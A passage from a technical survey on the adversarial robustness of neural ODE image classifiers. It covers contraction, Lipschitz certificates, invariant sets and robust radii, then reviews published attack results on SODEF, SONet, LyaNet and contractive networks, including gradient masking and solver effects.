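A designer may ask whether a contractive architecture excludes useful flows. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, answer this for two norms, the infinity-norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. They consider flows in which distances never grow, meaning that μ(J) ≤ 0 at every state. Their structure theorem says that a Lipschitz f has this property in one of these norms if and only if

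f(x) = −γx + φ(x)

for some γ ≥ 0 and some function φ with Lipschitz constant at most γ in the same norm.

One direction is immediate, because φ can increase distances at a rate of at most γ and the term −γx decreases them at that rate. For the other direction, Kuang and Lin choose γ large enough that J + γI has no negative diagonal entry at any state. In these two norms, the logarithmic norm differs from the ordinary norm only in using the diagonal entries themselves instead of their absolute values. The two therefore agree for J + γI, and the Lipschitz constant of φ(x) = f(x) + γx is at most γ.

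The theorem fails in the 2-norm. A pure rotation preserves Euclidean distances, but adding γx to it gives a map with Lipschitz constant √(γ² + 1), which is always larger than γ.

To train such a flow, Kuang and Lin use an ordinary neural network for φ, compute an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and set γ to at least that bound. This guarantees the property at every state without a penalty. Subtracting a further cx makes the flow contract at rate c. For matrices of size n, computing the bound takes about n² operations, the same order as evaluating the network. Eigenvalue methods in the 2-norm take about n³.

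The form of f also solves the step-size problem. An Euler step of size h gives

x + h·f(x) = (1 − hγ)·x + h·φ(x).

If h ≤ 1/γ, the Lipschitz constant of this map is at most (1 − hγ) + hγ = 1, so the discrete network never increases the distance between two states either. The designer therefore knows in advance which step sizes are safe.

These norms exclude some stable systems. Kuang and Lin prove that a diagonalisable linear system in the plane can have non-increasing distances in some weighted 1-norm or infinity-norm only if its eigenvalues a ± bi satisfy |b| ≤ −a, meaning that it rotates no faster than it decays. The system dx/dt = −x + 2y, dy/dt = −2x − y has eigenvalues −1 ± 2i. It contracts at rate 1 in the ordinary 2-norm, but no weighting makes it non-expanding in the 1-norm or infinity-norm. Hamiltonian designs with weak damping are also excluded.

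In Kuang and Lin's tests, their construction learned to reproduce trajectories of a flow in the plane and of a simulated network of four people's opinions. They have not yet applied it to image classification.

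## Whether outputs that stay close keep the same label

Designs with contraction are meant to keep the outputs of a clean and a perturbed image close together, which requires a bound on the distance between pairs of trajectories. With class equilibria, the two outputs may be far apart, as long as both lie in the region where the readout (the layers that turn z(T) into scores) gives the correct label.

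### Shrinking everything changes no label

The simplest contracting flow is dx/dt = −ρx, with ρ > 0. Over time T, it multiplies every state, and therefore every distance between states, by e^(−ρT). With ρ = 3 and T = 1, a perturbation shrinks to about 5% of its original size at the output.

Suppose a linear readout without constant terms follows the flow, so that the score of class i is w_i·x(T). The scores and the margin then also shrink to 5% of their values without the flow. Each input's highest score still belongs to the same class, so the network assigns the same labels as it would without the flow, and every robust radius is unchanged. If the readout has constant terms, multiplying them by e^(−ρT) also leaves the labels and radii unchanged.

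The flow lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change the predicted label. With two classes and a margin of 2, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 0.88. After the flow, the margin is 0.10 and the probability is 0.52.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. An amplification below 1 is therefore not by itself evidence of robustness. In their 2022 paper on Hamiltonian networks, Zakwan and colleagues nevertheless infer robustness from the flow having an amplification below 1. Their inference also requires that the margin does not shrink.

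### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), combines the two quantities in a formula. Let F be the function from images to scores, L its Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, and y the predicted class.

1. For any other class j, the difference F_y − F_j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2.
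2. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F_y − F_j then changes by at most √2·L·‖δ‖.
3. The label cannot change while this is smaller than the margin, so the robust radius is at least

margin/(√2·L).

The half-margin argument from the first section gives margin/(2L), which Ehrhardt and colleagues derive. This is 29% smaller than margin/(√2L) because the argument allows both scores to change by the full L‖δ‖ at once, which is impossible in the 2-norm. In the infinity-norm both scores can change that much, so the correct factor is 2.

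For a neural ODE between two linear layers with weight matrices A₁ and A₂, the Lipschitz constant L is at most ‖A₂‖·e^(νT)·‖A₁‖, where e^(νT) is the contraction bound. In the uniform flow, both the margin and L contain the factor e^(−ρT), which cancels in their ratio. Contraction enlarges the certified radius only if it shrinks the bound on L by more than it shrinks the margin.

A large margin is no more informative on its own. Brau and colleagues warn that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one, yet a far smaller change to the input may reduce that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 and tiny margins has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin while keeping L fixed. One loss function they describe penalises a training example whenever its margin is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius.

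Even a large ratio does not make a classifier useful. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* builds robust networks on purpose, as test cases for programs that check robustness. In this 2026 construction, D convolutional blocks each shrink infinity-norm distances by a factor λ < 1. The score of class y is a constant Γ plus a weighted sum of how far the features have moved from those of a chosen image, and all other scores are zero. The label is safe for perturbations of size ε if

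Γ > ‖w‖₁·L_front·λ^D·ε,

where w contains the weights of the sum and L_front is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the blocks. The margin at the chosen image is Γ, which contraction cannot shrink because it is a constant. Now take ten blocks with λ = 0.8, ‖w‖₁ = 5 and L_front = 2. The right side is 1.07·ε. Pixel values between 0 and 1 put every image within distance 1 of every other, so with Γ = 1.1 the network gives all images the label y. Its predictions are perfectly robust, and it has stopped classifying.

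Robust accuracy therefore counts an example only if its predicted label is both stable and correct. Béthune and colleagues prove that maximising the average certified radius, with errors counted negatively, can produce a classifier barely better than chance even when the two classes do not overlap.

### Two equilibria on a line

A flow with an equilibrium for each class behaves quite differently from uniform shrinking. Let the state be a single number with

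dx/dt = x − x³.

The equilibria at 1 and −1 are stable, and the one at 0 is unstable. The readout assigns one class if x(T) is positive and the other if it is negative. The solution is

x(T) = x(0)·e^T/√(1 + x(0)²·(e^(2T) − 1)).

The square root is positive, so x never changes sign. An input at 0.1 keeps its label until a perturbation moves it to 0, so its robust radius is 0.1 at every T.

The Jacobian, 1 − 3x², is −2 at both stable equilibria. This eigenvalue proves that they are exponentially stable, but it does not determine the robust radius. In the flow dx/dt = (x − 0.09)(1 − x²), for example, the eigenvalues at 1 and −1 are −1.82 and −2.18, both close to −2. But the basins now meet at 0.09, so for large T the robust radius of the input at 0.1 is about 0.01.

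Differentiating the solution for dx/dt = x − x³ gives the amplification of a small perturbation,

e^T/(1 + x(0)²·(e^(2T) − 1))^(3/2).

At the boundary, x(0) = 0, this equals e^T, its largest value over all inputs. With scores x(T) and −x(T), the margin is 2·|x(T)| and L is √2·e^T, so the certified radius is |x(T)|·e^(−T). For the input at 0.1:

| T | State x(T) | Amplification | Certified radius | Robust radius |
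| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 0.097 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.0067 | 0.1 |

Distances contract only where |x| exceeds 0.577, which makes 1 − 3x² negative. The amplification therefore rises until the state passes 0.577, at about T = 1.95, and then falls. But the label depends only on which basin the input lies in, and the basins meet at 0.

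The certified radius falls with T because L must hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. Inputs at 0.001 and −0.001 end up nearly 2 apart if T is large enough, which is correct because they belong to different classes. The certificate uses the same L for every input, so at T = 5 an input at 0.9 also gets a certified radius of 0.0067, although its robust radius is 0.9.

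Using only the local amplification leads to the opposite error. The linear radius of Panahi and colleagues, the score divided by its gradient, is 0.998/0.045 ≈ 22 at T = 5, about 220 times the true radius, because the formula applies the score's slow rate of decrease near 0.1 to the whole distance to the boundary.

Whether a state reaches the right region also depends on the readout. Suppose the readout assigns a label only to states within 0.1 of an equilibrium. The input at 0.1 then has no label until T = 3.02. At T = 5, starting states below 0.014 are still too far away to be labeled, so the robust radius of the input at 0.1 is 0.086.

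Kuehn and Wöhrer found that distances stretch most along the decision boundary. They liken classification to an unmixing process that forms one invariant region per class. A classifier that separates its classes through the flow must stretch distances somewhere, but it can still be robust if the stretching happens far from the data.

### One equilibrium for all classes

The stretching between basins is unavoidable if each class has its own equilibrium. Two equilibria stay a fixed distance apart, so a time-invariant system that contracts everywhere has at most one.

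A time-invariant system that is contracting on the whole space has exactly one equilibrium. Its flow map for a fixed time shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the map has a single fixed point. Every state on the trajectory through that point is also a fixed point of the map, so the trajectory never leaves the point. *Verifying k-Contraction without Computing k-Compounds* (2022) points out that many real systems have several equilibria and so lie outside contraction theory. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) gives the example of Hopfield networks used as associative memories, which are designed to have several equilibria, one for each stored pattern.

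Luo and colleagues object that methods enforcing a single globally stable equilibrium pull the features of different classes together, which shrinks the margins between them. Smaller margins do not reduce robustness if perturbations shrink by the same factor, as they do in the uniform flow. However, all classes merge in the limit of large T.

A contracting model can classify because T is finite. Zakwan and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that with a finite T and a tuned contraction rate, trajectories neither diverge nor reach the same point. Because the flow map is invertible, different states stay different, and a readout with larger weights can restore the scale of the scores. They used this approach in an earlier task with six points in the plane, combining a time-invariant contracting flow with a linear readout.

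Rounding limits this. If the classes start 2 apart and ρT is 20, they end about four billionths apart. Single-precision numbers near 1 are roughly a ten-millionth apart, so if the shared equilibrium is at 1, the computer stores the same output for both classes.

A contracting model that receives the image as a continuing input u can also separate the classes, because its equilibrium depends on the image. The result of Bullo and colleagues implies that the equilibria for two images at distance d are at most (ℓ/c)·d apart. If the closest two images of different classes are d apart and the designer wants their equilibria at least 2m apart, the gain ℓ/c must be at least 2m/d, but the same gain also applies to an attacker's perturbation.

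Contraction can also hold locally, in a separate region for each class. *Generalized Lyapunov conditions for k-contraction* (2023) includes a lemma for this case. If a system contracts on a closed set that no trajectory leaves, the set contains a unique equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in the set converges to it. For dx/dt = x − x³, the interval from 0.6 to 1.2 is such a set. The flow points right at 0.6 and left at 1.2, so no trajectory leaves, and distances between trajectories in the interval shrink at a rate of at least 0.08. This proves that an input at 0.7 keeps its label under perturbations of up to 0.1, although the true radius is 0.7. The proof does not cover the input at 0.1, which lies outside the interval.

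Changing coordinates to w = 1/x² − 1 extends the contraction to the whole basin x > 0. Since dw/dt = −2w, differences in w shrink at rate 2 everywhere in the basin. But w goes to infinity at the boundary x = 0, so contraction in w alone gives no lower bound on the change in x needed to cross it. That bound comes from converting the boundary back to the original coordinate.

A weaker property, 2-contraction, permits several equilibria. It requires areas to shrink but allows distances to grow. The system dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = −3y is an example, since its areas shrink at the rate 2 + 3x², which is at least 2 everywhere. In a time-invariant system with this property, every bounded trajectory converges to some equilibrium. Classification also requires knowing which one, and 2-contraction does not determine that.

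### What contraction costs in expressive power

Zakwan and colleagues write in both of their contraction papers that convergence to a single trajectory may limit what a neural ODE can represent, and that some loss may be unavoidable to increase robustness. Kuang and Lin, who also study contraction, see a fundamental trade-off between expressiveness and ease of computation in the 1-norm and infinity-norm.

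The MNIST results in the 2022 paper support the same conclusion. With 12 layers, the contractive network classified 89.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a similar Hamiltonian network without the damping and 96.9% for a residual network. Under the stronger of two levels of Gaussian noise, the contractive network's accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 23.5% for the undamped network and 34.0% for the residual network. The gain under noise is far larger than the loss on clean images, although random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

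It is less clear whether the loss of clean accuracy comes from limited expressive power. Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits regression but not classification, because it restricts the slope of the score and not the shape of the decision boundary. For example, if two classes occupy disjoint closed sets, the score can be half the difference between an input's distances to the two sets. Each distance changes by at most as much as the input does, so the score has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Its sign is correct on both sets, and it certifies each input in these sets against perturbations smaller than half the input's distance to the other set.

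They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that requires memorising each image. They attribute part of the poor reputation of such networks to the standard cross-entropy loss, which treats small scores as low confidence. After they adjusted the scale of the loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. Contractive neural ODEs with small outputs may have the same problem, and increasing the scale in the loss or the readout would be an easy way to test this.

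Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove a related result for networks closer to neural ODEs. Each of their residual layers has the form

x − τ·Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

which is one Euler step of a flow that descends a convex energy and so never increases distances. With ReLU activation and enough width and depth, these networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. They cannot approximate x² where its slope exceeds 1, but neither can any other function that meets the constraint. Murari and colleagues also note that common ways of enforcing the constraint reduce performance noticeably in practice, so a result about what a network can represent does not settle what training will find.

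*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* shows that neural ODEs with a linear layer on each side lose universal approximation, as described earlier, only if the designer limits both the flow map and the outer layers. If only one of them is limited, the network keeps universal approximation, provided that the state can have as many dimensions as necessary. A contracting flow with unconstrained outer layers therefore loses no expressive power in this sense, but it also guarantees no robust radius, because the outer layers can be steep enough to offset the contraction.

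### A region that trajectories do not leave

A classifier is robust if pairs of outputs stay close enough relative to the margin. The flow dx/dt = x − x³ shows that this closeness is not necessary, and robustness for this flow can be proved without comparing trajectories.

No trajectory leaves the set of states with x ≥ 0.05, because the flow points inwards at its only boundary point, where 0.05 − 0.05³ is positive. Every state in the set has the correct label for the input at 0.1, so that input keeps its label under perturbations of up to 0.05, for every T. The same check works at any boundary between 0 and 0.1, so the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to 0.1, compared with 0.0067 from the formula with L at T = 5.

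This proof evaluates f at one point and doesn't use the solution or the amplification. FI-ODE, the certificate of Huang and colleagues, uses the same principle when the image is a continuing input. In a high-dimensional state space, the boundary is more than a single point, and checking all of it is the largest part of the computation.

The check applies to the differential equation and may fail for the network that approximates it. An Euler step of size 1, as in an ordinary residual network, moves the state from 1.5 to 1.5 + 1.5 − 3.375 = −0.375, which is in the wrong basin, since the exact trajectory from 1.5 approaches 1. A certificate for a residual network has to show that each step stays inside the set.

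An invariant set is not necessary either, because a trajectory may leave the correct region and return before T. The network is robust if and only if it carries every permitted perturbation of the image into the correct region at time T. Bounds on pairs of trajectories and invariant sets are two ways to prove this without computing every trajectory.

### Which property proves which claim

In the table below, "safe set" means a set of states that all have the correct label and that no trajectory leaves.

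| Claim | What would prove it |
| --- | --- |
| The state for a clean image settles at its class equilibrium | Asymptotic stability, and a starting state inside the basin |
| All perturbed copies settle there too | A verified part of the basin that contains all their starting states; if the image acts throughout, convergence for every perturbed input |
| The output stays bounded for bounded inputs | ISS, with a readout that maps bounded states to bounded scores |
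| Similar starting states give similar states at time T | Incremental stability with a stated β at T, or a logarithmic norm bound |
| Similar continuing inputs give similar states | Incremental ISS with a stated γ, or a finite-time bound on the gain |
| Distances shrink from the start | Contraction in the attacker's norm with no overshoot factor |
| The label cannot change at time T for perturbations up to ε in the 2-norm | A margin above √2·L·ε, with L for the whole network; or a safe set that contains all perturbed starting states and remains safe for all perturbed inputs |
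| The label cannot change at any later time | The same safe set, with f pointing inwards or along its boundary at all times |
| Contraction enlarged the certified radius | A higher ratio of margin to L; a smaller L is not enough |
| The predicted label is correct | No stability property; this requires the true label |

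## What attacks on these models have found

For most of these designs, nobody has computed a robust radius on real images. Researchers instead attack the trained networks and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### What an attack measures

The common attacks differ in how they search for a perturbation that changes the label:

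- FGSM and PGD, the single-step and many-step attacks described earlier, both need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), and a third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and sees only the network's outputs.
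- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a different network and then tries it on the defended one.
- SPSA, like Square, needs no gradients. It estimates a good direction from the outputs for randomly perturbed copies of the image.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a weak search misses some adversarial perturbations. The bound can be very loose. In one test of SODEF on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 95.05% under FAB but fell to 3.34% under the full AutoAttack.

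Only a proof, such as FI-ODE's certificate, gives a lower bound.

Gradient masking can often be detected by comparing attacks. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so gradient attacks on the defended network should be at least as strong as transfer or gradient-free attacks. If they are weaker, they are following misleading gradients.

### SODEF on top of a robust network

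In 2021, Kang and colleagues tested SODEF with a feature extractor already made somewhat robust by TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They froze the extractor, replaced its last layer with a SODEF flow with T = 5 and a new last layer, and ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from the original network's 53.69% to 57.76% for an infinity-norm budget of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% for a 2-norm budget of 0.5. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

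Square was the weakest of the four separate infinity-norm attacks against the original network but the strongest against SODEF, which was already a warning sign. It reduced SODEF's accuracy to 62.21%, while the three gradient attacks left it between 64% and 83%.

Croce and colleagues retested the same configuration without using SODEF's gradients. They computed adversarial images for the original TRADES network and ran SODEF on them. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images.

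| Network and attack | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 2-norm, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES network alone, AutoAttack | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| With SODEF, AutoAttack images transferred | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| With SODEF, APGD images transferred | 52.2% | 58.2% |

The last row does not show the claimed gain. The 1.7-point difference in the infinity-norm is only 17 images, too few to show that SODEF does harm. But the attack did not use SODEF's weights, so an attack designed for the complete network might lower its accuracy further.

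Kang and colleagues had also tested a transfer attack, but they used AutoAttack to produce the images. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it or if the search fails. By their figures, the TRADES network correctly classified 85.48% of clean images and 53.69% of attacked ones, so AutoAttack had changed only about 32% of the transferred images. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves many of those images only just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different network may still classify them correctly. Croce and colleagues ran APGD for 100 steps on every image with three losses, and kept increasing the loss after the label had changed.

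This result also matters for AROS, the outlier detector that combines SODEF's penalties with an adversarially trained extractor. High robustness in such a system is weak evidence that the penalties help unless the same extractor with an ordinary classifier does worse under the same attacks. Those attacks need to include adversarial images made against the simpler network and then tested on the full system.

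### The jump between T = 6 and T = 8

Croce and colleagues tested SODEF only at T = 5. Its most striking results come from longer integration times and extractors without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, Kang and colleagues measured 4.87% robust accuracy at T = 5 and 79.10% at T = 10, for 2-norm perturbations of 0.5. At T = 10, an ordinary neural ODE reached 1.33% and TisODE 4.06%. CIFAR-10 shows the same jump, and the separate attacks help to interpret it:

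| T | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, APGD (cross-entropy) | CIFAR-10, Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.87% | 3.34% | 8.59% | 80.30% |
| 6 | 4.33% | 4.52% | 12.59% | 80.62% |
| 7 | 30.66% | 24.22% | 73.05% | 81.30% |
| 8 | 78.80% | 80.16% | 92.41% | 80.86% |
| 10 | 79.10% | 82.81% | 92.67% | 85.55% |

The Square attack leaves about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both T = 5 and T = 8. At T = 5 this greatly overstates robustness, because APGD finds adversarial examples for most of the images on which Square fails. At T = 8 the gradient attacks almost stop working, and the accuracy under AutoAttack, 80.16%, is nearly the same as under Square. This is about what one would expect if the network were no more robust than at T = 5 and only the gradient attacks had failed, but real robustness would give the same figures.

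The Square attack is even less informative on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under this attack was 87.05% at T = 5, when clean accuracy was 88.15%, so it had almost no room to rise as T increased.

SODEF at T = 10 also has a surprisingly high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 82.81%, even though its extractor had no adversarial training. The TRADES network had 59.42% under the same attack and budget, and 67.75% after Kang and colleagues added SODEF with T = 5.

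The robustness could be real. Convergence to class equilibria takes time, so perturbed states that are still on the wrong side of the readout's boundary at T = 5 might reach the right equilibrium by T = 10. One could check this by testing the adversarial images that the network misclassifies at T = 5 again at T = 10.

In a separate transfer test on CIFAR-10, at the default T = 5, PGD run directly on SODEF reduced its accuracy to 55.59%, while PGD images generated on a residual network without a differential equation reduced it to 34%. Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason. Their PGD was also weak. Its step size equaled its total budget of 0.1, so it could not make fine adjustments.

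A test of the linear flow f(z) = −CCᵀz in the supplement gave the opposite result. Accuracy was 29.2% under a direct attack, and 43.9% and 51.3% under transfer attacks from two other networks. Kang and colleagues conclude that the differential equation does not mask gradients under PGD. But this flow has a single equilibrium for all classes, so the test cannot rule out masking in a flow with several basins. Much of the model's robustness may also come from its fixed last layer rather than the flow. A network with the same fixed last layer and no differential equation kept 20.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.6% for a network with a trainable last layer.

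### How long integration can mislead an attack

As in the earlier flow with equilibria at 1 and −1, the amplification near a stable equilibrium shrinks as T grows, while the robust radius stays the same. The gradients that an attack uses shrink with the amplification.

Most attacks can still work when gradients are very small. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and 2-norm versions of PGD usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length. But the gradient must still point in the right direction, and a long integration can change its direction as well as its size.

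Take the same flow and add a second coordinate:

dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = −y/2.

Let the score be x(T) + 0.01·y(T), with its sign as the label. For an input at (0.1, 0), the boundary is effectively at x = 0, so the robust radius is 0.1 at both T = 5 and T = 10. Suppose the attacker may move the input by up to 0.15 in the 2-norm.

| T | Gradient in x | Gradient in y | Result of a 2-norm gradient attack |
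| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0008 | Moves x to about −0.05 and changes the label |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.00007 | Stalls at x ≈ 0.095 with the label unchanged |

Near the equilibrium, differences in x decay at rate 2 and differences in y at rate 1/2, so by T = 10 the gradient points almost entirely along y. A change in y has practically no effect on the label. PGD moves the input in that direction and gets stuck, although about one in nine points in the permitted disc has the other label. Random guessing would soon find one of these points, but it rarely works in the thousands of dimensions of an image. Even a smarter random search gets little guidance there from outputs that hardly change.

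An attacker can avoid the problem by finding the perturbation on a copy of the network with T = 5. That perturbation also changes the label at T = 10, because the basin boundary is the same. FGSM in the infinity-norm would also succeed, since it moves both coordinates by the full budget regardless of the size of each gradient.

This mechanism could produce a jump like SODEF's, which also appeared in a 2-norm test, but the published accuracy figures don't show whether it caused that jump. Finding out would require measuring the gradients as T increases, or attacking the T = 10 network through a copy that stops earlier.

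### SONet and solvers that choose their own steps

SONet, the antisymmetric design, at first looked better than adversarial training. Huang and colleagues trained it only on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the full SONet reached 61.62% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The often-quoted 62.35% belongs to SOBlock, a variant that replaces only the first layer of a residual network with the new block. Both results are for infinity-norm perturbations of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the paper compares them with a residual network trained with TRADES.

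| Test | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack also uses gradients, but of the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. Against SOBlock, it found an adversarial example for every image, while PGD had failed on more than half of them even with 1,000 steps. PGD and CW give similar figures for the TRADES network.

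Huang and colleagues trace the false robustness to the numerical solver. At each step, their default solver computes two estimates of the solution, treats the difference as the error, and shortens or lengthens the step accordingly. The step sizes therefore depend on the image and change as an attack alters it. In one example, the first step shortened from 0.262 to 0.244 during a PGD attack. Huang and colleagues argue that these changes disturb the gradients PGD follows.

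To test this, they trained networks with different solvers. With three kinds of adaptive solver, SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 58% and 71%. With two fixed-step solvers it was 0%, although accuracy on clean images remained above 92%. An ordinary neural ODE without the antisymmetric structure showed the same pattern, with 0% for fixed-step solvers and 36% to 43% for an adaptive solver. A neural ODE can therefore appear robust because of its solver, regardless of the equation's stability.

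The exact mechanism is less certain. The fixed-step solvers crossed the whole interval in a single step of size 1, while the adaptive solver took two or more, so either the adaptive step sizes or the number of steps could explain the difference. Making the error tolerance a hundred times stricter should have made the gradients more accurate, but SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 71.20% to 63.87%. And if the solver spoiled all gradients, CW should have failed too. The cross-entropy loss probably contributes, since its gradient becomes very small when the network is confident.

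SODEF's robustness doesn't seem to depend on adaptive steps in the same way. Kang and colleagues tried five solvers, three of them with fixed steps of 0.05, and accuracy under FGSM stayed between 68% and 71%. They report this comparison only for FGSM.

### Mixed results for LyaNet

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet in 2022 with ten steps of PGD, having trained it without attacked images. They trained a neural ODE with one state dimension per class by applying the penalty at random states, and a deeper network with a very large state by applying it along trajectories. The paper reports errors, which the table converts to accuracy.

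| Data and attack | Neural ODE | Same, LyaNet with random states | Deeper network | Same, LyaNet along trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST, 8/255 in each pixel | 22.10% | 53.67% | 8.15% | 6.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in each pixel | 24.30% | 41.03% | 11.21% | 8.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in each pixel | 7.23% | 8.92% | 2.88% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 127/255 in the 2-norm | 61.09% | 61.75% | 58.47% | 60.18% |

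LyaNet training with random states makes the network much more robust to infinity-norm attacks on the two datasets with ten classes, one of which is FashionMNIST. The gain almost disappears on CIFAR-100, where the state has 100 dimensions, and against 2-norm attacks. Training along trajectories instead makes the network slightly less robust to infinity-norm attacks.

This fits the weakness in the theory, which requires the decay condition to hold at states that clean trajectories never visit. But the two architectures differ in more than their training method, so we can't conclude from the table that sampling caused the difference. One entry may also be a copying error, because LyaNet's clean error and infinity-norm error on CIFAR-100 both match the ordinary residual network's to two decimal places.

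Ten-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a weak test of LyaNet. LyaNet is trained to make that same loss fall quickly, and SOBlock withstood 1,000 steps of PGD even though it was not robust. An attack on the difference between class scores would be the obvious next check.

### Tests from 2025

Zakwan and colleagues report results for their regularizers over ten training runs per model, which is unusual in this literature. Accuracy on clean MNIST images was 98% with and without the contraction penalty. The largest improvement was under random Gaussian noise, where mean accuracy rose from 45% to 79%. Under PGD with an infinity-norm budget of 0.03, it rose from 36% to 66%. On FashionMNIST, accuracy under the same attack rose from 11% to 26%.

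They also checked for gradient masking. The contractive network had 89.3% accuracy on PGD images computed on the unregularized network, and 64.9% when attacked directly. The direct attack should be much stronger if the gradients are informative, and it was. The model also uses ten fixed Euler steps and T = 0.1, so neither adaptive steps nor long integration can interfere with the attack. The gains are therefore more credible than SODEF's or SONet's, although they tested only FGSM and PGD.

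It is less clear that contraction caused these gains, because the settings guarantee very little contraction and the target rate hardly affected accuracy, as an earlier section explained. The penalty also adds up the absolute values of the filter weights, so it discourages large weights in general. Comparison with a network trained using an ordinary penalty on weight size would show how much of the gain depends on contraction.

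The budget of 0.03 is also a tenth of the 0.3 that Yan and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used on MNIST.

Luo and colleagues tested Zubov-Net on four image datasets against random corruptions, white-box attacks, which use the weights, and black-box attacks, which do not. They also tested it in combination with adversarial training. The design gives an attacker an additional reason to choose the loss carefully, because each class function has the form W = 1 − e^(−V). Its gradient therefore contains the factor e^(−V), which is tiny for classes whose equilibrium is far away (about two billionths at V = 20). Since W increases with V, the class with the lowest W also has the lowest V. The attacker can therefore use differences between the V values, whose gradients lack this factor, and still attack the same classifier.

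### Several kinds of stability on one network

To find out which kind of stability helps, a study would have to change only the kind of stability and attack each version of the model with a method designed for that version. None of the experiments above does this, though *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* comes closest. It compares six versions of a classifier with the same state size, T = 1 and the same kind of layers around the flow. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and under FGSM.

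| Version | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural ODE | 97.67% | 14.26% | 74.62% | 32.11% |
| Growth of distances limited by the smallest weight change | 97.72% | 61.93% | 76.23% | 47.27% |
| Same, changing only the diagonal of the weight matrix | 97.79% | 57.49% | 75.86% | 47.87% |
| Weights shifted by a multiple of the identity | 91.01% | 56.23% | 75.13% | 43.30% |
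| Distances never grow, by design | 90.20% | 55.62% | 75.15% | 41.03% |
| SODEF's fixed last layer | 97.91% | 15.52% | 74.06% | 30.39% |

All four versions that control distances are far more robust to this attack than the ordinary network. The two versions that limit growth with the smallest possible change to the weights do better than the one that forbids growth, both on clean images and under attack. This supports the paper's argument that a strict condition can do more harm than good.

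The comparison doesn't test asymptotic stability, because its SODEF version takes only the last layer and leaves out the stability penalties. It doesn't test input-to-state stability either. The method's growth limit δ is selected separately for each attack size, so each of its two rows can combine results from several networks, each tuned to the attack size it is tested on. The method also fixes the norm of the last layer at 1, which may improve robustness without any change to the flow.

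The only attacks used were FGSM and its 2-norm equivalent. How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation. When Zakwan and colleagues tested contractive networks with perturbations of at most 0.03, accuracy under FGSM and PGD differed by at most about 3 points. The CIFAR-10 perturbation of 0.006 is only about a fifth of the usual 8/255, so PGD might not lower those figures much. For larger perturbations, FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. With a perturbation of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 45.23% for an ordinary neural ODE under FGSM and 3.21% under PGD. The MNIST results at 0.10 need testing with a stronger attack before anyone can rely on them.

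Comparing accuracy across papers does not isolate the effect of contraction. On MNIST, the ordinary neural ODE in the weight-perturbation study had 74.70% accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 0.04, while the contractive network of Zakwan and colleagues had 68% at the smaller size of 0.03. If both papers scale pixels the same way, architecture and training affected accuracy more here than the contraction penalty did.

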